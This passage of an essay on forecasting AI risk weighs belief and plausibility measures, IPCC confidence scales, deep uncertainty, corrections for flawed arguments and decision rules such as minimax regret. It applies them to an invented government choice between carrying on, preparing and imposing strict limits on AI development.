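Two experts who both say that catastrophe has a 25% chance may mean very different things:

| C, N, I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks chance will decide. The second knows almost nothing, and the little evidence there is favours safety by three to one. A government could learn a lot by paying for research in the second case, but nothing in the first. Lohn wants officials to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence for the event is and how strong the evidence against it is.

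The answers might also reveal where people disagree. Lohn shows that the worried and sceptical groups whose estimates differed 250-fold could in principle have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics had much more evidence *against* it. But Lohn thinks the groups' actual arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed too.

The method works poorly when ignorance is large. In the second row of the table, raising C from 0.001 to 0.003 would double the probability from 25% to 50%, although the expert would still know almost nothing. The 25% also depends on Lohn's formula, which leaves ignorance out of the calculation. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give almost 50% for the second expert and 42% for the die. Anyone placing a bet or setting a budget still has to choose between such rules.

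Combining experts who disagree is harder still. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and each is certain of safety for the rest. Multiplying their figures gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe, 0.68 for agreement on safety and 0.29 for conflict. Yager's rule turns the conflict into ignorance. Dempster's rule, the classic method, discards it and scales up what remains, so Belief becomes 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. The results also depend heavily on whether the experts' remaining 85% and 80% represent certainty of safety or ignorance:

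| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of safety | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of safety | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of safety, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of safety, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The same two opening figures can produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Some of this spread makes sense, because two experts with separate reasons to expect safety should have a lower combined Belief in catastrophe than either has alone. But most AI forecasters have read the same reports, and both rules would count that shared evidence twice. Lohn suggests using logarithmic pooling here, which works somewhat like an average and gives about 17% when neither expert reports any ignorance.

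Combining sources that conflict severely can produce absurd results. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that it is concussion, and each leaves 1% for a brain tumour. Dempster's rule makes a tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible. Yager's rule gives almost total ignorance, which is more sensible but does little to help diagnose the patient.

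Lohn calls the variety of rules and results an important shortcoming and concedes that analysts have had more practice at estimating probabilities. The two extra questions are still worth asking because the answers are informative even if nobody combines them. Ordinary probability remains easier to score and use in decisions as a single summary figure.

### Likelihood and confidence

Climate scientists have a simpler way to separate the two kinds of information. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, uses one scale for how probable a result is and another for how well supported the finding is. On the probability scale, "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" means at least 90%, and "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is, how consistent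 it is, and how much experts agree.

Narayanan and Kapoor support a similar distinction, citing work by Friedman and Zeckhauser on why two forecasts with the same probability can have different implications for policy. They think forecasts of extinction fail on two measures of confidence, because they lack a sound basis in evidence and reasonable people's opinions vary too widely.

For the first step in the chain, a forecaster might write:

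*Unless companies or governments deliberately slow it down, AI is likely (at least 66%) to be at least doubling the pace of AI progress at one or more leading companies by the end of 2027 (medium confidence).*

The likelihood is a judgement based largely on METR's finding that AI already causes most of a near-doubling at Anthropic. Confidence is only medium because much of the evidence is secret, most of it comes from one company, and analysts disagree about how much of the gain came from extra computing for experiments.

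A sentence about the fourth step needs a different label:

*If superintelligence arrives, it is about as likely as not (33% to 66%) that world output will grow by at least 30% in some year within the following two decades (low confidence).*

The evidence here consists of economic models that nobody has tested at such growth rates and earlier technologies that may be poor guides. Economists also disagree about how much a few remaining human tasks would hold back growth. New evidence, such as the cost of the first factories run entirely by robots, should therefore move this estimate much further than another year of company data would move the first.

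The climate panel has often used likelihood terms only for findings with at least high confidence, unless it says otherwise. Under that convention, neither sentence could include a probability unless it stated an exception. Leaving out the 33% to 66% would avoid false precision, but readers would have to guess what the forecaster meant, and the NATO officers' answers suggest that those guesses would differ widely.

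## The case for treating the whole distribution as deeply uncertain

Under the climate panel's convention, forecasters would usually leave out the probability when confidence is low. Some analysts would do the same for much of the chain from self-improvement to very large outcomes. They object to broad timelines as well as single dates, because anyone who gives even a broad distribution is claiming to know how much weight each year deserves.

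The idea goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Under risk, people can calculate the odds, as with dice, or estimate them from records, as with house fires. Under uncertainty, they have no set of similar cases to count, as with the prospects of an entirely new kind of business. Knight accepted that people still make estimates under uncertainty, so the dispute is about how much to trust those estimates.

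Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, later built methods for making policy under such conditions. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, uncertainty is deep when experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of three things:

- the right model of how the system works
- the probabilities of the important unknowns
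- how to value the possible outcomes

Lempert (2025) warns in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that basing policy advice on predictions in these conditions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks of advanced AI are harder still to forecast, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. A regulator assessing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but knows what liver damage is and how to detect it. Some of the worst harms from AI may be ones that nobody has imagined, so forecasters can't assign them probabilities.

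### Models, probabilities and values

Researchers disagree about the right model at every step. In their RAND review of forecasts, Sarma and colleagues trace most of the real disagreement to three questions: whether today's methods will reach general intelligence with more computing and data, how fast AI will improve after that, and how quickly the economy will change in response. They suggest the field may resemble a science in its earliest stage, when researchers have no shared standard for what counts as evidence. If it does, more data alone might resolve very little of the disagreement.

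That description fits the first step less well than it did when the review came out in early 2026. METR's assessment of Anthropic led forecasters with quite different starting views to expect faster progress, which suggests they share some standards of evidence. The description fits the fourth step much better. Economists who expect explosive growth and economists who expect weak links to prevent it can both find support in the same century of steady American growth.

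People also disagree more about the probabilities of later steps in the chain. In METR's pilot survey, experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about acceleration when they assumed that AI could do long research projects. But eight weeks of discussion did little to narrow the 250-fold gap on the probability of catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues similarly consider trends in computing and investment, and the general movement towards earlier forecasts, to be robust signals, but give a low rating to specific dates and forecasts of economic effects.

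Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips, and then chip companies planned their research to meet it. A widely believed forecast of superintelligence by 2030 could attract the money that makes it come true, or frighten governments into preventing it. The probability therefore depends partly on how people react to the forecast.

Disputes about values don't affect the first three steps, since whether AI can do research does not depend on whether anyone wants it to. They matter for the fourth step when its definition includes a value judgement. Carlsmith gave a 95% chance that humanity's permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who would welcome AI as humanity's successor could reject that premise while agreeing with Carlsmith about every fact. Values matter even more when people decide what to do. Sarma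 and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still choose differently, because they weigh security against innovation differently.

Deep uncertainty therefore describes very large outcomes, the fourth step, much better than it describes recursive self-improvement, the first step, which people have begun to measure directly. General intelligence and superintelligence lie somewhere between.

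### Ranges and sets of probabilities

A forecaster who won't give one number for each step can give a range. Suppose each of the four conditional probabilities lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The product then lies between 0.5^4 and 0.9^4, or about 6% and 66%. The range for each step doesn't look extreme, but the highest product is more than ten times the lowest.

Learning more about one step does little to narrow the overall range. If new evidence put the first probability between 0.85 and 0.9, the low end of the product would rise slightly, to 11%, and the high end would stay at 66%.

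Treating each range as a distribution narrows the result. If every value from 0.5 to 0.9 were equally likely and the four values were independent, the product would fall between about 13% and 39% nine times out of ten. The narrowing comes entirely from these two assumptions, not from new information about AI. The independence assumption is probably false, because the same unknown facts affect several steps.

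Philosophers often represent deep uncertainty as a set of probability functions. The set is like a committee whose members each have exact and consistent probabilities for everything, and the forecaster believes only what all the members agree on. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* links the growing popularity of these models to the difficulty of representing agnosticism with a single probability function. Lohn's Belief and Plausibility measures also give a lower and an upper figure, but they start from the weight of evidence.

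A set holds more information than four separate ranges. Imagine a committee of two:

| Member | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |

The members disagree about every step, with answers ranging from 0.5 to 0.9, yet their answers imply the same probability for the whole chain. If the first member had instead given 0.9 for every step and the second 0.5, the range for each step would be the same, but the probability of the whole chain would range from 6% to 66%. These two cases would look the same in a survey that reports only the range of answers to each question.

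### When the argument itself may be wrong

Every probability in the chain comes from some argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation really gives the probability of an event *if the argument is sound*. The theory could be wrong, the model could leave something out, or someone could have made an error in the arithmetic. With X for the event and A for the claim that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

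P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The second part matters most when the calculated probability is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of disaster probabilities below 10^-40. Suppose the argument behind such a figure has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of disaster would be one in a million if it were. The total probability of disaster is then about one in a billion. That is still very small, but it is 10^31 times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

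The same correction changes some AI forecasts a great deal and others hardly at all. The table uses invented figures for the chance of a flaw and for the probability one would fall back on if there were a flaw:

| Calculated probability | Chance of a flaw | Fallback probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 10% | 20% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 95% | 30% | 10% | 70% |

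The first row starts from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for transformative AI by 2043, and the correction multiplies it by six. The correction also lowers a forecast of disaster from 95% to 70%. Extreme forecasts in either direction need arguments that are very unlikely to be wrong, and no argument about superintelligence has yet met that standard.

The fallback probability is hard to estimate. Someone who finds an error in an argument for catastrophe has removed one reason to expect it, but needs a separate reason to think the remaining risk is small. If nobody can defend any fallback figure, it could be anything from 0% to 100%. In the first row, the corrected probability would then lie between about 0.4% and 10.4%, a range whose width equals the chance of a flaw.

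### Dueling certitudes

The economists Dominitz and Manski apply the same arithmetic to missing data in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In a May 2024 US election poll, 54.4% of those who answered supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had answered. Without any assumption about the others, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Pollsters arrive at 54.4% by assuming that people who don't respond have the same preferences as similar people who do. Polling more people at the same response rate wouldn't test that assumption.

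Under Charles Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. Manski calls a strong belief without a credible basis an *incredible certitude*, and opposing beliefs of this kind *dueling certitudes*. For example, one commentator might be sure that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 while another is sure that it is impossible. Dominitz and Manski extend the criticism to people who spread exact probabilities over many possibilities without a credible basis, which is the main objection to a full distribution over AI dates.

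Dominitz and Manski also warn against the opposite error. A decision maker has to list the possible states of the world, and they suggest the word *nihilist* for someone whose list is so long that it ignores credible information. In their view, much of intelligence consists of drawing up a realistic list.

This is also why Dominitz and Manski doubt that present AI methods are leading to superintelligence. They find that published machine learning research mostly handles missing data with the pollsters' assumption, and they see no sign that systems built with these methods will choose credible assumptions better than people do. Their criticism of common practice is fair, but how researchers build and use today's systems is weak evidence about the judgement of later ones. They also allow that a new approach might succeed.

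Once the list of possible states is ready, they describe three reasonable rules for choosing between policies:

- **Expected welfare:** give each state a probability and choose the policy with the highest average result.
- **Maximin:** choose the policy whose worst result is least bad.
- **Minimax regret:** for each policy and state, find the *regret*, which is the gap between the policy's result and the best result available in that state. Then choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

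In symbols, where w(c,s) is the welfare from policy c in state s and π(s) is the probability of that state, the rules are:

expected welfare: max over c of Σ π(s) w(c,s)

maximin: max over c of [min over s of w(c,s)]

minimax regret: min over c of [max over s of (best welfare in s − w(c,s))]

Dominitz and Manski say that decision theory doesn't show any one of these rules to be more intelligent than the others. But they find minimax regret appealing, and Manski and two colleagues have proposed using it to combine competing climate models. Climate scientists have only one climate history to learn from, so several models can fit it about equally well. AI forecasters have the same problem, with a much shorter history to learn from.

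### Three policies and three futures

An invented example shows how the rules can disagree. A government can carry on as before, prepare (by paying for outside tests, monitoring inside AI companies and emergency plans), or impose strict limits on AI development. AI progress could be slow, fast with AI that people can control, or fast with AI that they can't. The scores measure how good each result would be for society:

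| Policy | Slow progress | Fast, controllable | Fast, uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 50 | 100 | −100 |
| Prepare | 45 | 80 | −40 |
| Strict limits | 20 | 20 | −20 |

Suppose the three futures have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. Only the expected value uses these figures:

| Policy | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | **55** | −100 | 80 |
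| Prepare | 50.5 | −40 | **20** |
| Strict limits | 16 | **−20** | 80 |

Each rule selects a different policy. Carrying on has the best average because the disaster is fairly unlikely. Strict limits have the least bad worst case. Preparing is not the best choice in any of the three futures, but it is never more than 20 points behind the best, whereas each of the other policies could end up 80 points behind.

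The choice under expected value depends on the 10% chance of uncontrollable AI. If the other two futures keep their ratio of five to four, preparing overtakes carrying on once that chance passes about 16%, and strict limits overtake preparing at about 67%. A government therefore only needs to know whether the chance is below 16%, between 16% and 67%, or above 67%.

### RAND's principles for strategy

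Sarma and colleagues recommend something close to the middle policy. They want governments to use forecasts as military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be terrible, and they don't wait for everyone to agree on its probability. The review's chapter on strategy sums up its advice in four principles:

1. Treat the move towards earlier forecasts as a real signal.
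2. Accept that some uncertainty will remain, because experts may keep disagreeing until events settle the question.
3. Give priority to investments that are useful in many futures, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems.
4. Match the timing of each response to its subject. Security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, support for innovation should continue throughout, and help for workers can respond to observed changes in jobs.

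These principles are a compromise between two arguments. The first is that if AI transforms the world in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe, while preparing early for a transformation that comes in 2050 would waste fairly little. The second is that too much caution also does harm, which is easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that a bad rule prevented.

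The third principle is the most useful because people who disagree about dates can still agree on it. It is weakest if AI progress is very fast. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their preparations would not be ready in time if human-level AI came before 2030, and forecasts have since moved toward earlier dates.

They also propose signs that should make governments reconsider their plans, such as AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, or AI that automates more than half of AI research. Both may be close. By the autumn of 2026, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a week, and in August AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. Sarma and colleagues advise against tying automatic responses to such signs, partly because AI has already passed many remarkable thresholds without much change in policy.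 But that history could also be a reason for automatic responses, since governments can easily ignore a threshold that doesn't commit them to act.

### Objections and replies

A person who refuses to state a probability still has to act, and the action implies something about the odds. In the example, a government that prepares is acting as if the chance of uncontrollable AI were between 16% and 67%. The university lecture notes *Deep Uncertainty* make a similar point about methods that compare policies across many scenarios. The result depends on which scenarios the analyst includes, so the selection serves as an implicit probability distribution. This objection is largely right, but it supports only a range, because nobody has to choose between 25% and 40% if both lead to the same policy.

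In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would never have imprecise probabilities. His argument uses two bets, here applied to AI. The first loses $10 if superintelligence arrives by 2040 and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it arrives by then and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever happens, so it would be foolish to refuse both.

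Someone with an exact probability who cares only about the money will never reject both bets, because the first is worth taking if the probability is below 60% and the second if it is above 40%. But suppose a forecaster's set of probabilities runs from 10% to 80%. The first bet's expected value then ranges from a loss of $5 to a gain of $12.50, and the second's from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If the bets are offered one after the other, the forecaster may see no compelling reason to take either, and so give up the guaranteed $5 from taking both.

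Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The obvious way to do this is to look ahead and judge the two bets together. A defender of Elga can answer that once someone has refused the first bet, the refusal shouldn't affect whether the second is worth taking. The dispute continues, but a government can avoid the practical problem by considering linked policies together.

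A forecaster who uses a set of probabilities can also learn too little from evidence. Suppose the set for some event runs from 1% to 90%, and evidence arrives that is ten times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. Updating each probability correctly gives a new range of 9% to 99%, which is higher but just as wide. If the set contained every probability between 0% and 100%, no evidence of this kind would change the range at all. To learn from evidence, the forecaster has to leave out some extreme probabilities at the start, and needs reasons for doing so.

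Rules based on the worst case or the largest regret give great influence to whoever describes the futures. Suppose a critic of regulation adds a fourth future, in which a government uses its new powers over AI companies to take permanent control of the country. In that future, carrying on scores 0, preparing scores −120 and strict limits score −150. Maximin and minimax regret now both recommend carrying on, even if the new future has a one-in-a-million chance. Expected value gives the same ranking as before even if the chance is 1%, but the critic could change that ranking too if they could make the loss as large as they liked.

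As a safeguard, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios and an independent group of insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and costs. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A federal programme has required them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to reveal neglected dangers and temper excessive pessimism, because a scenario has to be detailed enough for someone else to judge it. The proposal reintroduces probabilities, but they come from people with no stake in the scenarios.

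The most damaging misuse of deep uncertainty is to ignore evidence by answering every new measurement with "nobody knows the future." That was a weak answer about automated AI research once METR had published its assessment of Anthropic. A claim that something is unpredictable needs evidence like any other. Physicists, for example, can explain that nobody can predict a pinball's path for long because tiny errors in its starting position grow with every bounce. Someone who calls superintelligence unpredictable should also be able to give a reason, such as the lack of any tested theory of how the economy would respond to it.

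The AI researcher Richard Ngo defends some of this caution on different grounds. He thinks the hardest part of reasoning about the distant future is often finding the right questions and categories, so a precise forecast may address a badly chosen question. His main concern is that when someone announces a 90% chance of catastrophe, listeners who distrust such numbers will argue about whether anyone could know that, rather than discuss the reasons for the forecast. He suggests that forecasters instead say they have thought about it a lot and see very few plausible ways for humanity to survive. Listeners can then ask about those ways, whatever probability they would assign to catastrophe.

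This is good advice for starting a conversation, but nobody can score "very few plausible ways" or put it into a decision table. A speaker can avoid most of this problem by giving the reasons first and the number afterwards. Ngo also believes that disagreement about deep uncertainty often makes little difference to what people should do. That is true when one policy is best across the whole range, but less so when the range includes a threshold where the best policy changes.

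### Neither dismissal nor confident alarm

Not knowing what superintelligence would do isn't enough to justify either carrying on as before or stopping AI development, though people sometimes argue that governments should do one or the other for that reason. Both arguments also need an estimate of how likely the outcomes are. In the example, carrying on has the highest expected value only if the chance of uncontrollable AI is below 16%, and strict limits have the highest only if it is above 67%.

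Suppose the defensible range is 5% to 40%. Preparing is better than strict limits at every probability in that range, so the government can reject strict limits without settling on a number. It can't rule out carrying on, which is better than preparing at the low end, but it can compare how much it would lose by choosing wrongly. If the true figure is 5%, the expected value of preparing is about 8 points lower than that of carrying on, whereas at 40% carrying on is 17 points lower than preparing.

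Different scores would change the thresholds. If fast, controllable AI would cure most diseases, delay would do more harm, and justifying limits would take a higher probability. If uncontrollable AI would mean extinction, a much lower probability may be enough. Someone who argues for either policy therefore has to defend a judgement about the stakes and a bound on the probability, rather than just say that nobody knows.
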